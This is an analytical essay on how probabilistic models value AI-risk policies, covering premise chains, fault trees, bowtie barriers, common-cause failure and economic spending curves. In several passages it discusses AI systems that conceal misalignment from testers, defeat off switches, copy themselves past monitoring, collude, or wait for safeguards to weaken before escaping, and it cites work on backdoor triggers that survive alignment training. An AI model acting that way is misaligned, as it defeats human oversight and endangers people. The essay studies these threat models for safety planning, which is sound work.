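His discussion of testing gives a reason to expect this pattern. He expects ordinary tests to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless the system deceives its testers. As in the earlier example of testing and containment, the systems that pass would mostly be good at concealment. They could keep behaving well long after deployment, until seizing power is worth the risk of discovery, and premises 4 and 5 look worst for these systems.

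Halving the step's probability could even achieve nothing. This could happen if the mild failures had been serving as warning shots, and without them nobody prepares for the severe ones. If every severe case then ends in catastrophe, the total is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as before. That is an extreme assumption, and I know of no measurement of how strongly real programmes have this effect. Selection can also help, since a limit on the capabilities of deployed systems, for example, might remove the most dangerous cases first.

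A modeller can avoid the error by splitting the step by severity and carrying both groups to the end, or by re-estimating every later step assuming the policy is in place.

 

### Steps in series and routes in parallel

In a scenario chain, catastrophe requires every step to happen, so lowering the probability of one step reduces the benefit of lowering another. Halving the probability of Carlsmith's third premise lowers his estimate of catastrophe by 2.6 percentage points. Halving the fifth as well lowers it by another 1.3.

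The opposite happens when any one of several routes is enough to cause the same disaster. Suppose two independent routes each have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the risk is 51%. Closing one route lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 30%, and closing the other removes the remaining 30 points. The first closure lowers the risk by less because the route left open would still lead to catastrophe in some of the cases where the closed one would have.

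The effect is smaller when the risks are low, as it is for Elga and colleagues' separate dangers, and its size depends on whether the failures are independent. If both routes lead to catastrophe in the same 30% of worlds, closing one leaves the risk unchanged, and then closing the other lowers it by 30 percentage points.

A chain can contain parallel routes without showing them. If a safeguard lowers a misaligned system's chance of permanently taking power from 40% to 30%, it cuts the risk from a single attempt by a quarter. With three independent attempts by different systems, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 78% to 66%, a cut of about a sixth. With ten attempts, it falls from 99.4% to 97.2%. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers all power-seeking together, so his 40% is not a figure for one system. A modeller who measures a safeguard on one system and applies the result to that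 premise will overstate the safeguard's effect.

### Barrett and Baum's diagrams

Barrett and Baum represent both structures in one model, which combines an influence diagram with a fault tree. The fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

The catastrophe at the top of the tree is an AI with unsafe goals improving itself until it dominates humanity. This requires six conditions. Superintelligence must be possible, somebody must build an AI that can improve itself, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make them safe on its own, and it must not be deterred. These conditions are in series, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Below them are many parallel routes.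 For instance, a self-improving AI might be a new design or a copy of a human brain. The second route is itself a series of three steps, because engineers would have to scan the brain, translate the scan into digital form and run it.

Barrett and Baum add five interventions as decisions, each with arrows to the events it could influence:

- Review boards act on each kind of project and on whether developers build a superintelligence without any containment.
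- Enhancing human abilities acts only on slow self-improvement, because a fast version would leave even enhanced humans no time to respond.
- Confinement, which restricts what an AI can do to the outside world, acts on the chance that it escapes.
- Enforcement, in which other AIs restrain it, acts on the same event.
- Encouraging safety research acts on every way in which people can fail to make the AI's goals safe.

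The last of these produces 30 arrows, one for each combination of three kinds of attempt at safe goals (mathematical proof, training the AI as it grows, and anything else), five kinds of failure and two periods (before and during self-improvement). Barrett and Baum suggest that encouragement might easily get developers to attempt a proof before self-improvement, but might do little about missing theory once self-improvement has begun. To quantify this part, an analyst would need at least 60 probabilities, one with the encouragement and one without it for each arrow.

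They supplied no figures, because they judged that rigorous ones would need much more research. The model's structure still affects how valuable a research programme appears. If an attempt at safe goals can fail through bad theory, bad implementation, sabotage or some other cause, each with an independent 20% chance, it fails 59% of the time. Solving the theory completely lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, and then solving the other three problems one after another lowers it by a further 13, 16 and 20. A funder who judged theoretical research by the first reduction alone would undervalue a plan to solve all four problems.

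Uncertainty about a tree's gates can matter as much as uncertainty about its numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes a case in which both fail. If each safeguard fails half the time, independently, an OR gate gives a 75% chance of failure and an AND gate gives 25%. Perfecting one safeguard removes a third of the risk with an OR gate and all of it with an AND gate. Elsewhere in the tree, they mark some gates "AND/OR?" because the right one is unknown, and suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each.

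A decision can also make one step more likely and another less likely. Building a self-improving AI earlier may make its growth slower and easier to contain, but it leaves less time to make its goals safe. If a delay lowers the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the chance of failed containment from 0.4 to 0.5, the product is 0.2 either way. An analyst who draws only the arrow from the delay to unsafe goals will conclude that the delay cuts the risk by a fifth, from 0.2 to 0.16.

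### The Analytica model

In 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model using Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams. Users set the probability of each premise with a slider, and the model multiplies the six probabilities. They can also load the estimates of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request. The experts' totals vary widely, with a median of about 9%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the division into six premises.

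The model has no slider for a policy. Its makers list valuing mitigation policies among the advantages of modelling, but a user who wants to value one has to decide which premise it changes and by how much, move that premise's slider, and compare the results. The user also has to deal with all the difficulties described above, including selection.

A user can also give weight to broader arguments that do not depend on the six premises, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. This reduces the policy's estimated effect. Suppose the user takes the simple average of Carlsmith's 5.1% and an outside estimate of 2%. The research programme that removed 1.3 points from the chain now removes 0.64 points from the average, because changing the third premise doesn't change the outside estimate. The user has to decide whether the outside estimate should change too.

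The modellers can replace the single probability for each premise with a distribution fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers. The program then draws the six values independently. Widening the distributions around Carlsmith's figures lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each of six steps independently has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. The mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, the same as if every step were certainly 0.5. The median is the product of three low values and three high ones, about 0.4%. Relative to 0.5, a low value reduces the product by a larger factor than a high value increases it, so most draws lie below the mean.

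For a policy that removes a quarter of the risk, this is the difference between a reduction of 0.4 percentage points and one of 0.1. The mean is the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation because it is the share of possible worlds that end in catastrophe.

This result holds only if the draws are independent. Suppose the spread comes from two schools of thought, equally likely to be right, one of which gives 0.2 to every step and the other 0.8. The risk is then either 0.006% or 26%, and its mean is 13%, eight times the figure from independent draws. Cutting the risk by a quarter now lowers it by 3.3 percentage points. Martin, Chrisman and Englander acknowledge that the premises are probably correlated, but their model omits the correlation.

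### Is the median a better guide?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay that a health economist entered for a prize on forecasting AI risk, examines the contrast between the two averages. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers to six questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises gave a risk of 18.7%, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each question. Around half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the values and taking a root, was 1.6%, and he presented this as the best estimate.

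The geometric mean is the wrong average for deciding what a policy is worth. In the example of the two schools, it is 0.4%, which suggests that about 4 worlds in 1,000 end in catastrophe, when the true number is about 131. A policy that removes a quarter of the risk would lower it by 0.4 percentage points from a baseline of 1.6% and by 4.7 points from 18.7%. The essay's more useful claim is that the risk may be either very low or very high, and that it is worth a lot of money to find out which. The essay suggests preparing a different strategy for each case.

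He acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and his survey gives weak evidence that they are correlated. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Positive correlation between people's answers would make the direct estimate higher, but so would respondents counting routes outside the six questions.

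One of his questions shows how preventing one kind of catastrophe can raise a chain's estimate of another. To separate accidents from deliberate misuse, he asked for the probability that nobody orders the AI to do something catastrophic, and the average answer was 62.5%. Suppose a policy against misuse raises this to 80%. The product for out-of-control AI then rises from 18.7% to 23.9%, because more worlds avoid misuse and can still have an accident. If every case of misuse ends in catastrophe, the policy removes 12.4 points of misuse and adds 5.2 points of accidents, for a net reduction of 7.1 points. Counting only the reduction in misuse would overstate the benefit by three quarters, and counting only accidents would make the policy look harmful.

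### A network for cyber threats

Analysts have more data on AI-enabled cyberattacks than on extinction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling these attacks with a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without the decisions. A *root node*, which has no arrows leading into it, needs only a plain probability. Every other node needs a table with a set of probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

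Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money. One node, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four possible states and might depend on how widely available capable tools are and how well filters detect the messages. To represent a policy, the analyst changes the probability of a root node and recalculates everything downstream. Jackson and colleagues recommend changing each root in turn to find which has the most influence on the final risk.

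A small example with invented numbers has two root variables. There is a 60% chance that capable tools are widespread and a 50% chance that filters are weak. The chance of a large rise in phishing is 80% with widespread tools and weak filters, 40% with widespread tools and strong filters, 30% with scarce tools and weak filters, and 10% with scarce tools and strong filters. The overall chance is 44%. Lowering the chance of weak filters to 30% reduces it to 37.6%, a cut of 6.4 percentage points. If widespread tools were 90% likely, the same improvement in filters would cut it by 7.6 points. The table of conditional probabilities therefore includes the interaction between tools and filters, which an analyst using a list of separate effects would have to add by hand.

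Ranking the roots in this way shows which quantities matter, but not which ones a government can change. Jackson and colleagues hope that such networks will identify the defence with the largest effect, which requires giving each defence its own node and evidence about what it does. They warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing and that experts disagree. Where data are scarce, they would treat expert judgments as equivalent to a certain number of observations, so that real incidents gradually outweigh the judgments.

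They also note that existing networks of this type often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. This matters for policies because many safeguards slow attackers down or reduce the damage without stopping the attack. For example, if an attacker sends thousands of phishing messages, a filter that blocks nine in ten may barely change the probability at a node for "attacker gets a message through", even though far fewer people are deceived.

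### Does catastrophe or survival need more to go right?

A chain like Carlsmith's treats catastrophe as an outcome that requires many things to happen, which some of his critics think is backwards. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland argues that the division into premises may bias everyone who uses it towards low estimates. He says it focuses on how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the goal is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares his objection to that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it more natural to see many ways to fail. A commenter on an early version, posted as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

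Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He lists three ways a long chain can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. The second problem compounds quickly. Someone who believes each of six premises at 99% but writes 90% gets 53% instead of 94%. As partial checks, he wrote the three-premise version and restated the argument as a set of ways to be safe, which gave about 95%. He doubted that these checks helped much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of his six premises. In the discussion of the draft, he also defended breaking the question into parts, because a single overall guess can hide how many things the conclusion depends on.

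Restating an argument in positive terms does not change its result if the probabilities are consistent. The dispute is over facts, especially whether people can correct a failure after it happens. If they usually can, a catastrophe happens only after a long series of failures. Survival requires a long series of successes if many developers are building dangerous systems and one uncorrected mistake is fatal.

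The effect of a policy depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that needs every step to happen, and on how many steps have already been improved. Suppose catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, so the risk is 26%. Lowering one probability to 70% cuts the risk by 3.3 percentage points. Doing the same to the others in turn cuts it by less each time, and the sixth change cuts it by 1.7 points. Now suppose survival needs six things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, so the risk is 74%. Raising one probability to 90% also cuts the risk by 3.3 points, but each further improvement cuts it by more, and the sixth cuts it by 5.9 points. A funder could not tell the two situations apart from the effect of the first project alone.

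Martin, Chrisman and Englander think a modeller should be unsure which structure is right. If both structures get equal weight, the first improvement is worth 3.3 points and the sixth 3.8, so the returns hardly change.

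## Fault trees and safety barriers

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and chemical works model safety measures as barriers that may fail when something goes wrong. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a barrier fails when it is needed. A relief valve with a 1% probability of failure on demand stays shut, on average, in one of every hundred cases in which the pressure rises too high.

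An *event tree* follows one initial event forwards through the barriers in its way. The tree splits at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system tries to copy itself to outside computers. Monitoring misses half of such attempts, and network limits fail to stop 40% of those that monitoring misses. The branch where both barriers fail has a probability of 10% × 50% × 40%, or 2%.

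A *bowtie diagram* joins a fault tree, like the one Barrett and Baum drew for superintelligence, to an event tree at an event in the middle called the top event. The fault tree on the left leads from several threats to the top event, with preventive barriers along each path. The event tree on the right leads from the top event to its consequences, with barriers that limit the damage.

In all of these diagrams, a barrier multiplies the risk on its path by its probability of failure. Adding a barrier that fails 40% of the time removes 60% of the path's risk, and improving it until it fails 30% of the time removes a quarter of what was left. So a barrier is a relative risk reduction that applies to only some of the paths, and the effect of improving it is

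relative cut in total risk = share of the total on the barrier's paths × relative cut in its probability of failure.

### Layers of defence against extinction

The simplest barrier model of extinction has one path and three barriers, which Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call prevention, response and resilience in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. The probability of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the probability that a danger gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience.

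Halving any of the three factors halves the result, so they advise comparing how many times a budget could halve each factor rather than how many percentage points it would take off. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100%, because an impact that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one. They would therefore spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and little on response.

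They also conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, since returns within each layer diminish. But spreading the money is better only if each further halving of a layer's failure probability costs more than the last. If every halving costs $1 billion in every layer, $3 billion cuts the risk to an eighth however the funder divides it, even though each halving within a layer removes fewer percentage points than the one before. If a layer's first halving costs $1 billion and its second costs $2 billion, $3 billion cuts the risk to a quarter when spent on one layer and to an eighth when split equally among all three.

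Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers, but they discuss *risk factors*, which weaken several defences at once. One of their examples is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the congestion meant that planes had to taxi on the runway. A war that doubled the chance of failure at each of the three layers would multiply the risk of extinction by eight. A modeller who counts a peace treaty's effect on only one layer would miss most of its value.

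### A bowtie for loss of control

A preprint posted without peer review in June 2026 applies the bowtie to AI. Its top event is humans losing control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategy. Six threats lead to that event, each with two or three preventive barriers. The table gives the most likely values from the preprint's appendix. The last column is the threat's probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers.

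| Threat | Probability | Preventive barriers, with the chance that each fails | Risk on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| An AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| An AI pretends to share its makers' goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
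| An AI's goals become impossible to correct | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| An AI defeats its off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an AI that obeys them | 10% | Access control and licensing 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

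The six paths add up to 12.4%. The preprint gives every input a range, with failure probabilities for preventive barriers between 30% and 80%. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 draws. The median risk is 12.8%, and 90% of the draws fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

Adding the paths' probabilities assumes that the threats are mutually exclusive, but an AI that deceives its makers, gathers resources and then disables its off switch is on three paths at once. The assumption barely changes the total, since treating the paths as independent events, any of which is enough, lowers the average from 12.9% to 12.2%. But the inputs don't fit the assumption. The most likely probabilities of the six threats add up to 89%, and in roughly one draw in ten the probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

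On the right-hand side of the bowtie, the preprint rates the severity of six consequences from 7 to 10, multiplies each rating by the probability of that consequence, and adds the results. It reports the total, 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, as the expected severity if humans lose control, and takes this as a sign that the barriers on that side would absorb about three quarters of the harm. But the consequence probabilities already include the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor the total is about 14, which exceeds the scale because several consequences can happen together and the sum counts each in full. The probability of the worst outcome, disempowerment or extinction, is easier to interpret. The inputs imply about a 23% chance that all three barriers against it fail if humans lose control, which makes its overall risk about 2.9%.

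Many of the inputs are loose readings of other people's estimates. For the third path, the appendix cites Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment to support both the probability of the threat and the failure probabilities of two of the path's three barriers. It also cites Ord's 10% as a basis for how often alignment techniques fail, although Ord was estimating the whole risk from AI. The preprint's agreement with expert estimates is therefore weak evidence for the model, since similar estimates were among its inputs.

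### Which barriers matter most

To find the most influential inputs, the preprint moves one group at a time to the bottom or top of its range. Moving the probabilities of the six threats changes the total most, to 8.2% or 17.9%. Among the barriers, alignment techniques have the largest effect, a relative change of about 10.5% in either direction. International governance and the shutdown mechanisms have effects of 5–6% each, and access control has the smallest, about 4%.

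The formula for a barrier's effect reproduces this order almost exactly. Every barrier's range extends ten points on either side of its most likely value, so the ranges don't show which measures have the most room to improve. The differences between groups come mainly from how many paths each group is on. The table applies the same test to the four groups in the preprint's ranking and to two measures that the ranking omits.

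| Group | Paths | Cut in total risk at the bottom of its range |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power (omitted) | 3 | 11.5% |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 10.5% |
| Interpretability and monitoring (omitted) | 2 | 7.0% |
| International governance | 2 | 6.3% |
| Shutdown mechanisms (two barriers) | 1 | 5.2% |
| Access control and licensing | 1 | 4.3% |

Limits on computing power would have ranked first if the preprint had tested them. Dividing each group's effect by the number of paths it acts on nearly reverses the preprint's order, with shutdown mechanisms at 5.2% per path, access control at 4.3%, alignment techniques at 3.5% and governance at 3.2%. The ranking therefore depends on where the modeller placed the barriers, and other placements are just as reasonable. For example, the power-seeking path has no alignment barrier, although preventing an AI from seeking power is one of the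 main purposes of alignment research. Adding one there raises the effect of alignment techniques from 10.5% to about 13%.

The test also covers only improvements to existing barriers, so it doesn't measure the effect of creating one. The 12.8% figure assumes that all the barriers exist, including international governance frameworks that block 45% of what reaches them. Without those frameworks, the model's average risk rises from 12.9% to 16.6%. In the model, creating the frameworks therefore reduces average risk by 3.7 percentage points, while improving existing ones by ten points reduces it by 0.8. The preprint's ranking is based on improvements of the second kind, so it doesn't show which new policies would reduce risk most.

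### Why the interval is so narrow

The preprint's interval for the risk is only 3.1 points wide, while the survey it cites for comparison gives a range of 10–80% for loss of control. The interval is narrow mostly because the model draws each of the 23 inputs on the left-hand side (six threats and 17 barriers) independently. When some inputs come out high, others usually come out low, and the errors cancel. The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign that the model is consistent and robust.

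The preprint's simulation draws a separate failure probability for each path, even when the same measure appears on several, so alignment techniques might fail 37% of the time on one path and 53% on another in the same simulated world. Using a single draw for each measure wherever it appears widens the interval by about a fifth. The interval widens much more if all 23 inputs rise and fall together, as they would if one underlying fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, determined them all. The median is still 12.8%, but the interval becomes 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the preprint's.

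The average rises by less than a percentage point, to about 13.6%, so drawing the inputs independently makes little difference to a funder who cares only about the expected risk. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the risk might exceed some limit. The preprint's simulation almost never produces a risk above 20%.

### Barriers that fail together

A model can also let the barriers themselves fail together, which can raise the average much more than drawing their failure probabilities together. A flood that stops all the backup pumps in a nuclear plant would be one such *common-cause failure*. According to the textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures*, nuclear risk analysts have taken these failures into account since the early 1970s, and the Norwegian offshore oil and gas industry has focused on them since the mid-1980s.

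The simplest way to represent them is the *beta-factor model*. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every barrier at once, and that the rest are independent. If n barriers each fail with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The table gives the result for barriers that each fail half the time.

| Number of barriers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.2 | β = 1 (failures coincide) |
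|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 50% |

A fourth barrier halves the risk if failures are independent, cuts it by about a quarter if a fifth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.2), and does nothing if the barriers always fail together. When β is 0.2, extra barriers cannot reduce the risk below 10%, so the mitigable share for redundancy is 80%. The formula is an approximation for small probabilities. An exact calculation that keeps each barrier's failure rate at 50% gives a risk of 17.9% for three barriers.

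Shared causes of failure matter far more when the barriers are reliable. If three pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion if they are independent. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance rises to one in ten thousand, which is a hundred thousand times higher. For three barriers that each fail half the time, sharing a fifth of the failures (β = 0.2) raises the risk by less than a third. The barriers in the bowtie preprint fail so often that assuming independence seems to make little difference, but the assumption would matter much more if the barriers improved.

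Nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models, in which a shared cause may disable only some of the barriers, and they estimate the fractions from records of failures at real plants. Modellers of AI safeguards have no comparable record and have to guess β. One reason to guess high is that, unlike a failing pump, an AI trying to escape might wait until every barrier is weak or look for a method that defeats all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that a deliberate agent can anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them.

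### Do alignment techniques share their failures?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask to what extent AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. In the beta-factor model, this advantage disappears when a tenth of each technique's failures have a cause common to all ten.

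They then compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for safety in money or performance.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Several AIs collude.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
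- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. In the second, an AI does the rating. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and that the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion.

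Their table has no probabilities, so the following example uses invented ones to show the effect of such overlap. Suppose each condition has a 10% chance of holding, independently of the others, and a technique fails if any of its conditions holds. Human feedback then fails 41% of the time. The other two techniques fail whenever it does, so all three fail together 41% of the time. A modeller who multiplied their separate failure probabilities would get 9%.

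Dung and Mai think a different pair of techniques is more promising. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. According to their table, the only weakness the two clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. With the same invented figures, both fail together 13% of the time. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques can be combined.

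The analysis is exploratory, as they emphasise, and the table probably overstates the overlap in one place, because its condition about capabilities covers two different problems. Human feedback fails when systems become too capable for people to judge, while AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail when one generation of models is far ahead of the last. Steady progress to very high capabilities would therefore defeat human feedback but not necessarily the other two. The table also lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for AIs to solve, as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, although they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

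They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and control measures, which may well fail for different reasons from training techniques. Some experimental evidence of shared failure comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, which found that standard alignment techniques, even in combination, could fail to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

For a research funder, a technique's own failure rate can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 40% of the time. Adding a technique that fails 20% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails, leaves a 20% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 40% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard, leaves a 16% chance, even though that technique fails twice as often.

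### When the independent model is good enough

A defender of the simple model can reply that a funder often needs only a ranking, and that shared causes raise the risk under every option. This is partly right in the beta-factor model, where an analyst doesn't need to know β to compare improvements that reduce only independent failures. With three barriers and β at 0.2, for example, the 16.4% risk consists of 10 percentage points from the shared cause and 6.4 from independent failures. Cutting one barrier's independent failures by a quarter removes 1.6 points, and cutting another's by half removes 3.2. The second option would still be better if the shared cause contributed 1 point or 30.

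The reply fails when one of the options acts on the shared cause, because an independent model has no shared cause. With three barriers, adding a fourth lowers the risk to 12.6% and halving β lowers it to 14.1%, so adding a barrier is better. With four barriers, adding a fifth lowers the risk to 11.0% and halving β lowers it to 9.1%, so halving β is better. In the independent model, adding a barrier is always better. That model also underestimates the total risk, which matters when comparing AI with other dangers.

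The bowtie preprint's ranking is a harder case because its barriers differ in strength. If failures overlap as much as possible, so that the other barriers on a path fail whenever the best one does, the average risk rises from 12.9% to 39%, and the weaker barriers on each path don't reduce it. Improving the limits on computing power still cuts the risk most, by 12.3%, followed by improving alignment techniques, at 10.7%. Both cuts are almost the same as before. But the same ten-point improvement to international governance or to the shutdown mechanisms no longer reduces the risk, because each of their paths already has another barrier at least as strong.

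## Economic models of risk and spending

A barrier model estimates the effect of improving a safeguard but not the cost. To estimate how much a society should spend on AI safety, economists need a curve that links spending to risk, and the answer depends largely on the curve's shape. Jones's model is the most fully developed example.

### Deriving the curve

In Jones's model, δ₀ is the baseline risk and φ is the share of it that spending can remove, so spending cannot reduce the risk below (1 − φ)δ₀. Jones assumes that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

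Suppose that spending one whole year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk. A second year's GDP removes the same fraction of the remainder, so after k years' worth of GDP the removable risk has shrunk to (1 − ξ)ᵏ of its original size. A country that spends a share s of its GDP every year for T years spends sT years' worth, which leaves a risk of

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ˢᵀ.

Jones writes the same curve as

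δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αNx),

where each of N people spends x, measured as a share of income, and α is the effectiveness of spending. The two formulas agree when αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

In his baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 years of GDP over the decade. Since 0.5 to the power of 1.58 is about 0.33, this spending eliminates two thirds of the 0.5 percentage points of risk that can be removed. Total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, a cut of 0.33 percentage points, or one third in relative terms.

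Returns diminish as spending rises. Spending the first 1% of GDP a year for the decade lowers the risk by 0.033 points, while raising spending from 14.8% to 15.8% lowers it by 0.012 points.

The values of φ and ξ matter a great deal for large budgets, but experience with small budgets would not reveal them. Suppose a second analyst thinks that all of the risk is removable (φ = 1) but that a year's GDP would remove only 29% of it. At 1% of GDP a year, this analyst expects a cut of 0.034 points, almost the same as Jones's 0.033. Yet the best amount to spend is about 25% of GDP on this analyst's assumptions and 15.8% on Jones's. Nobody has spent even 1% of GDP on AI safety, and telling the two curves apart would take more than that.

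### Choosing the amount

The person in Jones's model gives up consumption now for a better chance of being alive later. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar's worth of lost consumption matters exactly as much as the risk it removes. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life.

The *elasticity* of risk to spending is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Life is valued in years of consumption, and an American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. For a rough estimate, Jones multiplies 180 by an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives spending of about 1.8% of GDP. The full baseline case uses an elasticity of 0.275, which is why spending is so much larger.

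Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper for a conference and put question marks beside the 0.01. Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the year on the slides must be a slip, since they respond to a 2025 paper), compares the two results, which rest on elasticities that don't come from data. The rough elasticity implies spending about $1,000 per person, and the calibrated curve implies 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

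Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Share of removable risk removed | Remaining risk | Relative reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 67% | 0.67% | 33% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 44% | 0.39% | 22% |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2 | 80% | 1.20% | 40% |
| Mitigable share 0.2 | 5.9 | 33% | 0.93% | 7% |
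| Mitigable share 0.8 | 20.8 | 76% | 0.39% | 61% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 15% | 0.93% | 7% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 87% | 0.57% | 43% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 44% | 0.78% | 22% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 75% | 0.62% | 38% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 44% | 0.78% | 22% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 76% | 0.62% | 38% |
| Some value on future people | 29.5 | 87% | 0.56% | 43% |

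Halving the baseline risk or the value of life gives 8.3%, and halving the mitigable share would too, because the choice of spending depends only on the product of the three. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than Jones does and someone who thinks safety work is less effective than he does can therefore agree on a budget without noticing that their reasons differ.

Optimal spending is lower than in the baseline both when ξ is 0.2 and when it is 0.8. At 0.2, each dollar reduces risk so little that it is soon better spent on consumption. At 0.8, spending 1.25 years' worth of GDP removes 87% of the removable risk, so further spending would achieve little. Between these values, optimal spending peaks at about 15.9% of GDP when ξ is slightly below 0.5, so Jones's baseline happens to be almost exactly at the peak. The size of the optimal budget is also a poor guide to how good a programme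 is, since society is much better off with ξ at 0.8 than at 0.5 but spends less.

### Ten years of effect and one year of cost

In dollar terms, the best policy in Jones's baseline seems to cost four times what it is worth. Jones values a life at $10 million, so cutting risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person. The policy spends 15.8% of GDP per person, which is $85,000, so it costs each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years.

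As a simpler check, his slides from August 2025 describe a baseline in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000 per person.

The explanation seems to be a mismatch of units. The term αN includes the factor T, so the equation counts the effect of ten years' spending on risk. But it compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the consumption lost in only one year. Solving the equation on this reading reproduces his 15.8%. His introduction doesn't have this mismatch, because it spreads the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk over two decades, at about 5% of income a year.

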